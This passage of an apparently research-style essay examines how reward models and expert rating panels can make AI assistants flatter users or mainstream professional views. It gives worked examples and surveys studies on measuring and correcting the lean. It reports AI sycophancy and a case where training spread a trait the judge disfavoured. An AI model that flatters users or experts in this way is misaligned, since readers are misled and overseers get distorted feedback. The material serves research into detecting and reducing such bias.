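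The main weakness is how the researchers produced the answers used to measure the tilt. They instructed the model to support the user in some answers and to put accuracy first in others, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or less hedged. Because the researchers did not control for length or tone, some of the measured tilt may be a preference for an encouraging style.

The experiments tested agreement with users, not with experts, so the 30 to 40% figure does not apply to flattery of professional orthodoxy. No comparable estimate exists for doctors or economists.

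### Growth without a biased panel

The theorem implies that a trait grows if it accompanies high reward, whatever the reason, so checking only the raters can miss the cause. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this by training a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

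Reinforcement learning on those rankings still raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-N sampling, keeping the best of 16 answers, raised it from 20% to 60%. This method also increased the share with four outside reward models, even though all four preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. The share stopped growing when the two kinds of answer were about equally good, but it still tripled, from 11% to 33%, when the answers with the word were only slightly better.

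Something similar could happen with a school of thought. A model that has read many polished textbook accounts of mainstream economics, and fewer accounts of its rivals, may explain the mainstream view more clearly. Fair-minded economists would prefer those answers for their clarity, and training would then make the mainstream view more common. A test that used pairs of answers matched for quality would find no lean in the panel.

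Hahm and colleagues tried several methods that other researchers had designed to make reward models more robust, and also collected new comparisons in repeated rounds. These approaches either let the trait spread or limited it but weakened the answers. Hahm's team deliberately built the link between the trait and answer quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. An easy precaution is to compare the quality of the model's orthodox and dissenting answers before the panel sees them, and to improve whichever set is worse.

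### When the lean does not grow

Training changes a model less when it is already confident. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift shrinks towards zero as the starting share of orthodox answers approaches 0% or 100%. But enough pressure can still move a fairly confident model. If the assistant starts by giving the orthodox answer 1% of the time, a lead of 0.85 points raises this to 2% at a pressure of 1, but to 41% at a pressure of 5. If it starts at 0.01%, the share is still below 1% at a pressure of 5. Such high confidence should protect many plain facts, which a good model gets right nearly every time before anyone rates its answers. Contested questions have less protection. A model that already gives the orthodox answer 99.9% of the time may also be flattering orthodoxy before the panel has any influence on it.

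A few outstanding answers can also reverse the drift. The calculations above assume that the scores of orthodox and dissenting answers differ only in their average. Suppose that every orthodox answer scores 1, while nine in ten dissenting answers score 0 and one in ten scores 2. The orthodox answers still lead by 0.8 points on average. From a start of 60%, their share rises to 71% at a pressure of 1, then falls to 42% at a pressure of 3 and 9% at a pressure of 5, because strong pressure favours the highest scores. Likewise, a few superb orthodox answers can take over on a question where the average lead is zero. A laboratory that trains with strong pressure therefore needs to check the highest scores as well as the averages.

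### Subtracting the lean

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy for sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. They calculate its size by averaging e^(β × reward) separately over the agreeing and the correcting answers:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average for agreeing answers ÷ average for correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. This penalty produces the model closest to what ordinary training would have given, among all trained models that agree with users' mistakes no more often than the starting model did. In the example of balanced evidence, the penalty is exactly 0.85 at any pressure and returns the orthodox share to 60%. The share does not fall to 50% because the penalty only stops training from raising it.

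Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. They did not test either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar agreement score. The method depends on detecting whether an answer agrees with the user, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. Training against an unreliable detector may also teach the assistant to exploit the detector's errors.

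A penalty for agreeing with experts would be much riskier than the original penalty, because experts are usually right. The original applies only when the user is known to be wrong, so with a reliable detector it would never penalise a true answer. Suppose the assistant starts by telling 80% of people with colds that antibiotics will not help, and that doctors rate this answer 2.35 points above the alternative. Of those points, 1.5 reflect its correctness and 0.85 come from the doctors' lean. Training at a pressure of 1 raises the share of correct answers to 98%, but the penalty formula would cancel the whole lead and bring the share back down to 80%. A flat penalty of 0.85 would do less harm, but the assistant would still give the wrong answer to 5% of people instead of 2%.

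To avoid this, the laboratory would have to know where its experts favor a view more strongly than the evidence supports, and the experts may be unable to say. The detector might also react to the language of clinical guidelines in general, in which case the assistant could raise its score by leaving out accurate references to them.

The penalty is easier to defend on a short list of questions where outside evidence has revealed the lean, such as questions about treatments that failed in recent trials. For other questions, correcting the comparisons themselves is probably safer.

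### Does the lean come from the panel at all?

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and some of its preferences may come from that earlier training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same comparisons, yet one ranked variations of "Freedom" first and the other variations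 of "Love". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early and stabilised about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. After that many comparisons, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

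Few expert panels will produce 100,000 comparisons, which would cost $1.5 million at ten minutes each and $90 an hour. When a reward model is trained on a small panel's comparisons, its scores may therefore depend a good deal on its base model, so a lean in those scores does not prove that the experts shared it.

But this is far from showing that pretraining causes orthodoxy flattery. Christian and colleagues studied one-word answers about broad values, not professional opinions, and the reward models they trained themselves had only two or three billion parameters. Internet text includes medical guidelines and many folk remedies, so a base model could lean either way. Christian and colleagues also confirmed that enough comparisons change a reward model's preferences.

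Studies also disagree about when in training sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through their training. On questions of opinion, most of the increase in sycophancy in two families came before the stage that uses preference comparisons. That stage added nothing in one of them and 7.2 percentage points in the other. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's agreement with users more than doubled when it learned from comparisons. The size of such increases depended on the difference in sycophancy between the models that wrote the winning answers and those that wrote the losing ones. An expert panel could likewise pass on the habits of whichever model writes the better answers.

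Part of the conflict may come from measurement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can change its answer because the user's claim strongly affects it or because it held the answer weakly, and that later training mostly alters how firmly it holds its answers. Different kinds of sycophancy may also start at different times. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models began to follow suggested answers very early in pretraining, and another in which they began to abandon correct answers when simply challenged, mostly after later training.

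The effect of training also depends on how much the compared answers differ in the values they express. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that a model acquires most of its values while learning to imitate sample answers, and that widely used preference datasets mainly reinforce them because the winning and losing answers express similar values. When the researchers used answers whose values differed more, the comparisons could override what the model had learned earlier. A panel that mostly compares two mainstream answers will therefore do little to correct an existing lean, while one that often chooses between answers from rival schools of thought could shift it considerably in either direction.

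The two explanations can both be true, and their effects multiply. In the main example, the starting share of 60% came from earlier training and the lead of 0.85 came from the panel. A reward model can also inherit a lead. With a perfectly balanced panel and an inherited lead of 0.3 points, a pressure of 5 would still raise the orthodox share from 60% to 87%. To find the source, a laboratory can train reward models from two different base models on the same panel's comparisons, then train reward models from the same base model on comparisons from two different panels. If the lean changes with the base model, hiring different experts will not be enough to remove it.

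## Testing whether a reward model favours the mainstream too much

A laboratory can look for orthodoxy flattery before it trains an assistant, because a reward model will score any answer. Deciding what score would be fair is harder. A reward model that prefers mainstream answers may have picked up its raters' prejudices, or it may have learned that the mainstream is usually right. The four tests below each use a different standard to distinguish these explanations: a source's track record, the evidence available at an earlier date, a rival school's ratings, or an answer established by outside evidence.

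### Swap the name or the side

The simplest test is to take an answer that cites a mainstream authority, make a copy that cites a less mainstream one instead, and have the reward model score both, much as Javdani and Chang did with economists. Another version leaves names out and changes which school of thought the answer supports. If the mainstream version scores higher, the gap is orthodoxy flattery only to the extent that it exceeds what the source's record, or the evidence for the school's view, would justify.

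A language model asked to change one feature of an answer often changes others too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing two rewrites of each answer. A language model rewrote the answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both versions. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair.

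The researchers tested four reward models and three commercial assistants acting as judges. Overall, these models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The reward models did so more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists. None of the five features involves a school of thought, so the 39.4% figure doesn't measure how often the models flatter orthodoxy. A majority of three people is also a noisy standard, so even an excellent reward model would sometimes contradict it.

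The jargon result matters for expert panels because mainstream answers often use a profession's technical language. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. That corresponds to a reward difference of less than 0.2 points, yet the trained reward models favoured jargon far more often than the human judges did. Both versions in a matched pair therefore need the same amount of technical language, or the test will partly measure a preference for jargon.

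Other researchers have swapped the names of sources, but they tested assistants rather than reward models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, first without sources and then with invented ones. Eleven favoured claims from both government bodies and newspapers over claims from either private individuals or social media users. Repeating the less favoured source's claim could reverse the preference, so a tester should mention each source equally often.

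Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each under ten attributions. When the statements had no source, average agreement was above 90%. One model, Deepseek Reasoner, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should hold the official position, so the low score may reflect a mismatch between the author and the claim rather than distrust of the author.

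The same problem could spoil a test of schools of economic thought. If the tester puts Karl Marx's name on a defence of free markets, the reward model may lower the score simply because the attribution is false. The tester can avoid this by inventing economists with plausible affiliations.

A tester can swap only the features they have thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest others by comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They then added each suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. With the best version of their system, both changes moved the score as predicted for 41 to 48% of suggestions, depending on the reward model. The method might reveal, for example, that a reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain the phrase "guidelines recommend", but someone would still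 have to decide whether those answers deserve the extra points.

### How much should a good name be worth?

Suppose a laboratory suspects that its reward model overrates a mainstream economic institute compared with a less mainstream one. It prepares two versions of an answer to each of 400 questions, differing only in which institute they cite. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The version citing the mainstream institute scores 0.60 points higher on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the pairs.

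standard error = 1.5 ÷ √400 = 0.075

The 95% confidence interval for the average gap therefore runs from 0.45 to 0.75. With 100 pairs, it would have run from 0.31 to 0.89.

The laboratory now needs to know how large the gap should be. It finds 100 past claims from each institute that later evidence has settled, and 80 of the mainstream institute's claims were right, compared with 70 of the other's. It also has the reward model score some plain factual answers, and the correct ones score 1.5 points higher than the incorrect ones. If an answer's score should rise in proportion to its chance of being right, then:

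justified gap = (0.80 − 0.70) × 1.5 = 0.15 points

The actual gap is four times as large, an excess of 0.45 points. After allowing for chance in the scores and the track records, the 95% interval for the excess is about 0.22 to 0.68, so the reward model very probably overrates the mainstream name. At an optimisation pressure of 3, an excess of 0.45 would turn a 50% to 50% split between two answers into a 79% to 21% split.

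The same 0.60-point gap could also be reasonable. If the institutes had been right 90% and 40% of the time, the justified gap would have been 0.75 points, so the reward model would have had no excess preference for the mainstream institute.

An authority's track record will be the hardest number to find. Few authorities have made 100 claims that have since been settled, and those claims may have been easier than the ones still in dispute. One way around this is to invent two institutes, state their records in the prompt, and check whether the reward model's scores change in proportion to those records. A good record should also count for less when the answer explains its evidence in full, because readers can then judge the claim for themselves.

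### Go back to before the profession changed its mind

When a good trial overturns an established practice, it often shows that doctors had been too confident in it. A tester can recreate the situation just before the trial and check whether the reward model would have rewarded that confidence.

For each practice, the tester collects the studies that were available at the time. A specialist in research methods, who does not know the result of the later trial, grades how strongly those studies support the practice. The reward model then scores two answers to a prompt that includes the studies. For knee surgery in 2001, one answer might say that the operation relieves arthritis pain, and the other that many patients report relief but no large trial has compared the operation with a sham one. When the evidence is weak, the cautious answer should score higher. The reward model favours the mainstream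 too much if the confident answer leads by a similar margin whether the evidence is weak or strong.

About half the practices should be ones that later trials confirmed. If the test included only practices that later trials overturned, a reward model could pass by penalising support for every established treatment. Including confirmed practices also makes it possible to check the specialist's grades, which are of little use if practices with weak grades failed no more often than the others.

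The biggest problem is hindsight, because the language model underlying the reward model may have read about the reversal. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the public training data of the open model OLMo 2 and found all the medical reviews they were using as test questions. The older reviews appeared more often, so the model's memory could also favour the outdated view.

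Testers could use only reversals that happened after the base model's training data ended, but there may be very few. They could also disguise the practice by changing the treatment and the disease while keeping the size and design of each study. They would then write two versions, one calling the treatment standard practice and the other calling it a new proposal. Remembering the real reversal would help the reward model much less, and testers could measure how many points the words "standard practice" add.

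Two existing datasets could supply questions, but neither is ready to use. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. Eight language models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three possible verdicts. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, which is not a reversal of a consensus.

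In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines and gave models each old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but included the revised advice in full in only 77.9% of its answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 58.5%, but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. Many of its other errors were omissions, such as a missing condition that decides which patients should have a treatment.

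Qwen3-4B kept outdated content more often when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%). A test for orthodoxy flattery needs revisions that change strength or certainty, because such flattery is mostly excessive confidence.

Models can also misread the studies. According to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), leading models given the same studies as a medical review failed to match its conclusion in at least 37% of cases. A tester should therefore count mistakes in both directions, because only a surplus favouring the old consensus suggests deference to it.

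The same approach could work for reward models that judge research. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used it as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. The larger version of the reward model picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs. Citations measure the profession's attention, and nobody checked whether the more-cited papers were right. A tester could give the reward model papers that researchers ignored for years until other work proved them correct, and see how it ranks them against fashionable papers from the same period.

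### Train on one school and test on another

A laboratory with raters from two schools of thought can train a separate reward model on each school's ratings of the same answers. Both reward models should start from the same base model. Christian and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of ten public reward models in which the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how the reward models ranked words.

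The two reward models then score matched pairs of answers on questions where the evidence is balanced. Suppose the model trained on school A's ratings scores A's answers 0.9 points higher on average, and the model trained on school B's ratings scores B's answers 0.5 points higher. Averaged across the two models, A's answers lead by (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.2 points, and each model departs from that average by 0.7 points in favour of its own school. The 0.7 points come from the difference between the two sets of ratings and would count as orthodoxy flattery. The 0.2 points could come from the base model, better writing in A's answers, or a belief that both schools share.

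Two reward models will differ somewhat even if their raters belong to the same school. To measure this variation, the laboratory can split each school's raters into two groups and train a model on each group. If models from different schools differ no more than models from the same school, the difference is not evidence of a school's influence.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) have already built most of this design for another purpose in *TIGER*. They trained five reward models from the same base model, one for each of five raters. The raters, two PhD researchers and three AI models, had all scored the same 2,000 research ideas. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher would prefer, on requests it had not seen in training.

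| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Predicts PhD researcher 1 | Predicts PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Swapping one researcher's ratings for the other's caused a drop of only 2 to 5 percentage points, while using Claude Haiku's ratings caused a drop of 22 to 34. Some of the larger drop may come from the set-up, because the reward models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review and learned from seven scores instead of one. Two researchers can't represent two schools of thought, but the experiment shows that a reward model can learn one person's preferences from 320 requests with five ideas each. A laboratory could afford to repeat the experiment with ten raters from each school.

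This test works well for tracing a lean to the raters, but it can't establish which school is right. If the evidence favours school A, some of its reward model's preference for A's views is warranted. And if both schools make the same mistake, their reward models will agree and the test won't detect it.

### Use disputes that outside evidence has settled

A tester can collect questions that experts disagreed about and that outside evidence later settled. For each question, the tester writes two equally clear answers, one orthodox and one dissenting, and has the reward model score both. The set should include some questions on which orthodoxy was right and some on which it was wrong.

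Suppose the orthodox answer leads by 1.9 points when it is right and by 0.3 when it is wrong. If orthodoxy and correctness have separate effects that add up, the reward model's lean towards orthodoxy is the average of the two leads, 1.1 points, and correctness is worth 0.8. If the profession is right on 60% of similar questions, the reasoning used for the two institutes justifies (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.8 = 0.16 points of that lean. The remaining 0.94 would count as orthodoxy flattery.

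Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest existing evidence in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, though they tested assistants rather than reward models. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. Four language models, which did not see the results, predicted what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them respectively, although they saw each classification before judging it.

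Of the contested findings, 878 matched one of the two expectations. The intervention side was right in 507 cases and the market side in 371. Twenty assistants tried to predict the results from a description of each study's setting, and 17 of them were more accurate when the finding suited the intervention side. On average, the assistants correctly predicted 70.3% of those findings and 59.8% of those that suited the market side. When the researchers matched the two groups by topic and difficulty, the gap narrowed only from 10.5 percentage points to 9.5.

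Much of this gap could come from the published record alone. The intervention side was right in 57.7% of the 878 findings. An assistant that knew only this proportion, and guessed the intervention side at random 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the intervention findings and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of about 15 points. The assistants predicted the intervention side 59.5% of the time, only slightly more often than it was right. Matching the groups doesn't remove this effect, because an assistant can apply proportions it learned from the literature to any set of questions.

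The direction of the mistakes is more informative, since an assistant that only copied the record's proportions would err about equally often in each direction. Lee and colleagues found more mistakes towards intervention than away from it, with the surplus equal to 2.3% of all mistakes for the closed models and 7.3% for the open ones. The models do seem to lean towards intervention, but less than the accuracy gap suggests.

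A lean toward intervention is also not necessarily the orthodox view among economists, who mostly support free trade but also support taxes on pollution. The accuracy gap ranged from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade, though the trade group had only 38 findings.

The experiment also cannot connect the lean to expert raters, because nobody outside the companies knows who rated the models' answers. In two open Qwen models, the gap was already 11.5 and 9.9 points before the models learned to follow instructions. It grew to 16.4 and 20.3 points afterwards, so later training may have added to it. Three of the newer models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate on the market side. Their developers have since released newer models, so the average may not describe today's assistants.

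The answer key is the most serious limitation for anyone testing an expert panel. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the profession's leading journals, and they acknowledge that these journals may publish some results more readily than others. If the journals' referees share the panel's assumptions, the key will reflect them, and the test will count flattery of orthodoxy as accuracy. A laboratory needs answers that the profession does not control, such as the outcomes of past economic forecasts or the results of large trials whose organisers promised to publish whatever they found.

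Raters would also have to look these answers up. *EconCausal* (2025), the benchmark that Lee and colleagues extended, includes a small comparison between three economists and AI models. On one task, the economists were right 70.0% of the time, about the same as the closed models' 68.9%. Each economist answered only ten questions per task, and the questions were not limited to their own subfields. But if economists rated such answers from memory, their ratings would probably depend a good deal on what they already expected.

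### Whose opinions do public reward models favour?

Researchers have also compared reward models' preferences with opinion surveys, where there is no right answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score every possible reply to 493 questions from American surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the replies of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which would be surprising if the models had learned the views of highly educated professionals.

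A laboratory could adapt this audit by replacing the demographic groups with schools of thought and using surveys of doctors or economists. It would first have to put the scores on a common scale, because a reward model whose scores are all close together produces nearly equal percentages and will appear to agree with any group that is evenly divided. A close match with the profession also wouldn't prove flattery, since a survey records what experts believe, not how good their evidence is.

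Even a clear lean may not come from raters' opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to distinguish true statements from false ones, after removing the few that were explicitly political. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. The researchers could not fully explain this. Part of the lean may be warranted, for instance on climate change, because they did not match the paired statements by strength of evidence.

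As a control, a laboratory can train a second reward model on plain facts, starting from the same base model as the one trained on expert ratings, and test both on the same matched pairs. If both favour the mainstream equally, the expert panel is probably not the cause.

Some audits measure a model's priorities rather than its beliefs. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate 640 policy scenarios from 0 to 100. High unemployment lowered its rating by 16 points, while high growth raised it by only 3. Four other models of that period also responded most strongly to unemployment. Calling this a mistake requires a value judgement about how much growth is worth a given rise in unemployment. The audit can therefore show a laboratory its model's priorities, but not whether the model flatters professional orthodoxy.

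### The comparison nobody has published

The most direct test would be to train one reward model on experts' ratings and another on lay people's ratings of the same answers, then compare how strongly each favours the profession's view. No published study appears to have done this.

A few studies have come close. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to the same 30 medical questions from an online forum. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and possible harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding, so their ratings can't be compared directly. The researchers also didn't train reward models on the ratings.

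The necessary ratings already exist in MultiPref, the dataset that Jha used to compare crowd-workers' choices with experts'. Jha did not train a separate reward model on each group's choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes reward models that were trained on this dataset but tested against the majority vote of all raters, which hides any difference between the groups.

If both groups declared ties equally often, removing ties and very long answers, as the *ResponseRank* team did, would leave a laboratory with about 14,500 choices from each group. It could train several reward models on each group's choices, all from the same base model, and run the four tests on them. This would need no new raters, and most of the work would be writing the test questions.

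A test using MultiPref could still miss a real effect. Its experts hold graduate degrees in many different subjects, so they may share no orthodoxy to pass on. And 14,500 choices are far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to remove most of the gap between base models. Both sets of reward models would probably keep many of the base model's preferences, so a small difference between them would not show that expert and lay raters teach the same lean.

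## Recruiting experts from rival schools of thought

When a reward model favours its raters' school of thought, the laboratory can recruit raters from a rival school. Hiring more people from the same school would help much less, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

### How much another rater adds

Suppose that raters score answers, and that a rater's error is the difference between their score and the correct one. The correlation r measures how closely two raters' errors match. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall together. If every pair of raters has the same r, the average of n raters is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

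n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging ratings cancels much of the error peculiar to each rater, but none of the error they all share. Nine raters are therefore worth about 2.1 independent ones if their errors correlate at r = 0.4, and 5 if r = 0.1. At r = 0.4, a hundred raters are worth only about 2.5 independent ones, which is roughly the limit (1/r) for a panel of any size.

This makes large panels of similar experts poor value. *ProMedical* (2026) describes a panel of licensed physicians who needed about 30 minutes to compare each pair of medical answers. At $90 an hour, nine physicians' ratings of one pair would cost $405. If r were 0.4, those nine ratings would be equivalent to roughly two independent opinions.

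The best measurements of r so far come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average r was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

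Agreement among these judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Human experts can be more alike than that. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied professional economists' survey forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1968 to 2023. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990, who are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.80 and 1.7 at 0.58. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasters.

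An oil shock or a pandemic surprises all forecasters, whatever their theory, which gives them a reason to err together that raters don't have. The errors of economists rating written answers may therefore be less correlated. A laboratory can measure r, the correlation between its own raters' errors, by giving them some questions with known answers.

### What a rival school adds

Mixing schools helps if two people from different schools share fewer errors than two people from the same school. Suppose r is 0.4 within each school and zero between schools, and a panel has three raters from each of three schools. Each rater then has two colleagues with a correlation of 0.4 and six with none, so the average correlation is (2 × 0.4 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 0.1. The nine raters are worth 5 independent ones, compared with 2.1 if they all came from one school. If the correlation between schools is 0.2, which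 is probably more realistic, the average is 0.25 and the panel is worth 3.

AI judges show a similar pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops. The errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they came from different families. Mixing families reduced the overlap in errors but left most of it, so the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges.

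The closest test with human schools of thought also comes from economic forecasting. *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts* (Batchelor and Dua, 1995) examined forecasts by a panel of American economists. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that the panel had 22 members, who forecast output, inflation, profits and unemployment up to 18 months ahead. Batchelor and Dua classified 43% as Keynesian, 20% as monetarist and 12% as supply-side, based on the assumptions the economists reported using. Averaging forecasts reduced the error more when the economists' assumptions differed, and differences in assumptions helped more than differences in forecasting method.

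The overall gains were modest. Averaging the forecasts of any two economists cut the mean squared error by 9.2%, and averaging ten cut it by 16.4%. Both figures imply a correlation of about 0.82 between forecasters' errors, close to the one that Diebold and colleagues found for growth. The supply-side group had only two or three members, so their personal habits could have affected the comparison between schools.

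Armstrong collected other evidence that supports this. In one study of company earnings, combining two sets of professional analysts' forecasts cut the error by 0.6%, while combining analysts' judgement with a statistical projection cut it by 5.2%. In another study, four groups of physicians with different kinds of experience predicted which of 231 intensive-care patients would survive. Averaging all four groups' predictions reduced the error score by 12% compared with using one group's. These physicians did not belong to rival schools, but they had probably noticed different things about the patients.

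### Which schools get seats

Some current medical panels are far from this design. All 86 physicians who checked reasoning steps for *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reward models, work at top-tier hospitals in China. Two physicians working independently agreed 85% of the time on whether a step contained an error. That level of agreement is reassuring for plain mistakes, but it cannot reveal a habit that such hospitals share. In *ProMedical*, when two physicians disagreed, a third, more senior physician decided, and the dataset recorded the result as a consensus. If senior physicians tend to hold the older view of a treatment, this rule will favour that view.

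A laboratory that recruits from rival schools has to decide which schools qualify. It could require that a school's members do as well as other candidates on checkable facts, and that the dispute concern something the evidence leaves open. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage would pass both tests, while a group that denies that vaccines prevent measles would fail both. Members of every candidate school must accept the factual questions as fair, or the largest school could use them to exclude its rivals.

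The laboratory must also choose between equal and proportional seats. Suppose that three schools make up about 78%, 11% and 11% of a profession. On a panel of nine, proportional seating would give seven seats to the largest school and one to each of the others. If raters have a correlation of 0.4 within schools and none between them, that panel is equivalent to 3.1 independent raters, while a panel with three seats per school is equivalent to 5. But the more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate. If the largest school is large because it is usually right, equal seats give too much influence to people who are usually wrong.

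The number of raters from a school need not determine its influence on the reward. A laboratory can recruit equal numbers from each school, so that it measures their views equally well, and decide afterwards how much weight to give each. For forecasts, Armstrong recommends equal weights unless there is strong evidence that some sources are more accurate. A school's record on disputes that later evidence settled would be such evidence.

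Adjacent disciplines can supply raters who have less at stake. A panel on prostate screening might include epidemiologists and general practitioners as well as urologists, who treat the cancers that screening finds. Older studies of medical panels found that specialty affected ratings more clearly than any other characteristic of the panelists. But epidemiologists may know little about how modern operations are done, so it would be sensible to ask them about the trials and urologists about the surgery.

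Comparing countries' guidelines is a simple way to find disputes that a national panel of raters might miss. In 2024, for example, an official American task force recommended that women have a mammogram every two years from the age of 40 to 74. England's screening programme invites women every three years from 50 until they turn 71. Raters who all came from one of these countries could easily treat its schedule as a medical fact. Some of the difference may reflect budgets and values, so raters should see the reasons for each guideline as well.

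Whoever lists the schools has considerable power over the result. A professional society may leave out its critics, and an AI company may prefer raters who will not cause controversy. A committee with members from several schools would be a better choice, especially if it published how many raters each school gets and why. The company could then change those numbers and see which of the assistant's answers change.

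### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

A varied panel achieves little if the laboratory then trains one reward model on everyone's pooled choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this with two groups of simulated raters. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices 70% of the time and the second's 67%. When the second group outnumbered the first ten to one, accuracy for the first fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the second rose only to 72%.

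The researchers instead train a separate reward model for each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm can work it out. It starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices, retrains both models on their assigned raters, and repeats. In a test where GPT-4 played the raters, following preferences the researchers had written, the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Real economists' preferences overlap much more, so the laboratory should also ask them which school they belong to.

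Even when each group has its own reward model, developers still have to train a single assistant. Chakraborty and colleagues use an algorithm that, at each step, finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant the lowest score, then trains the assistant to raise that score. In one experiment, the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. An assistant trained on a single reward model beat the untrained model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards, but in only 45% by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 58% and 60%. The experiment involved no experts, and its figures are rough because GPT-4 again judged the comparisons, on just 50 prompts.

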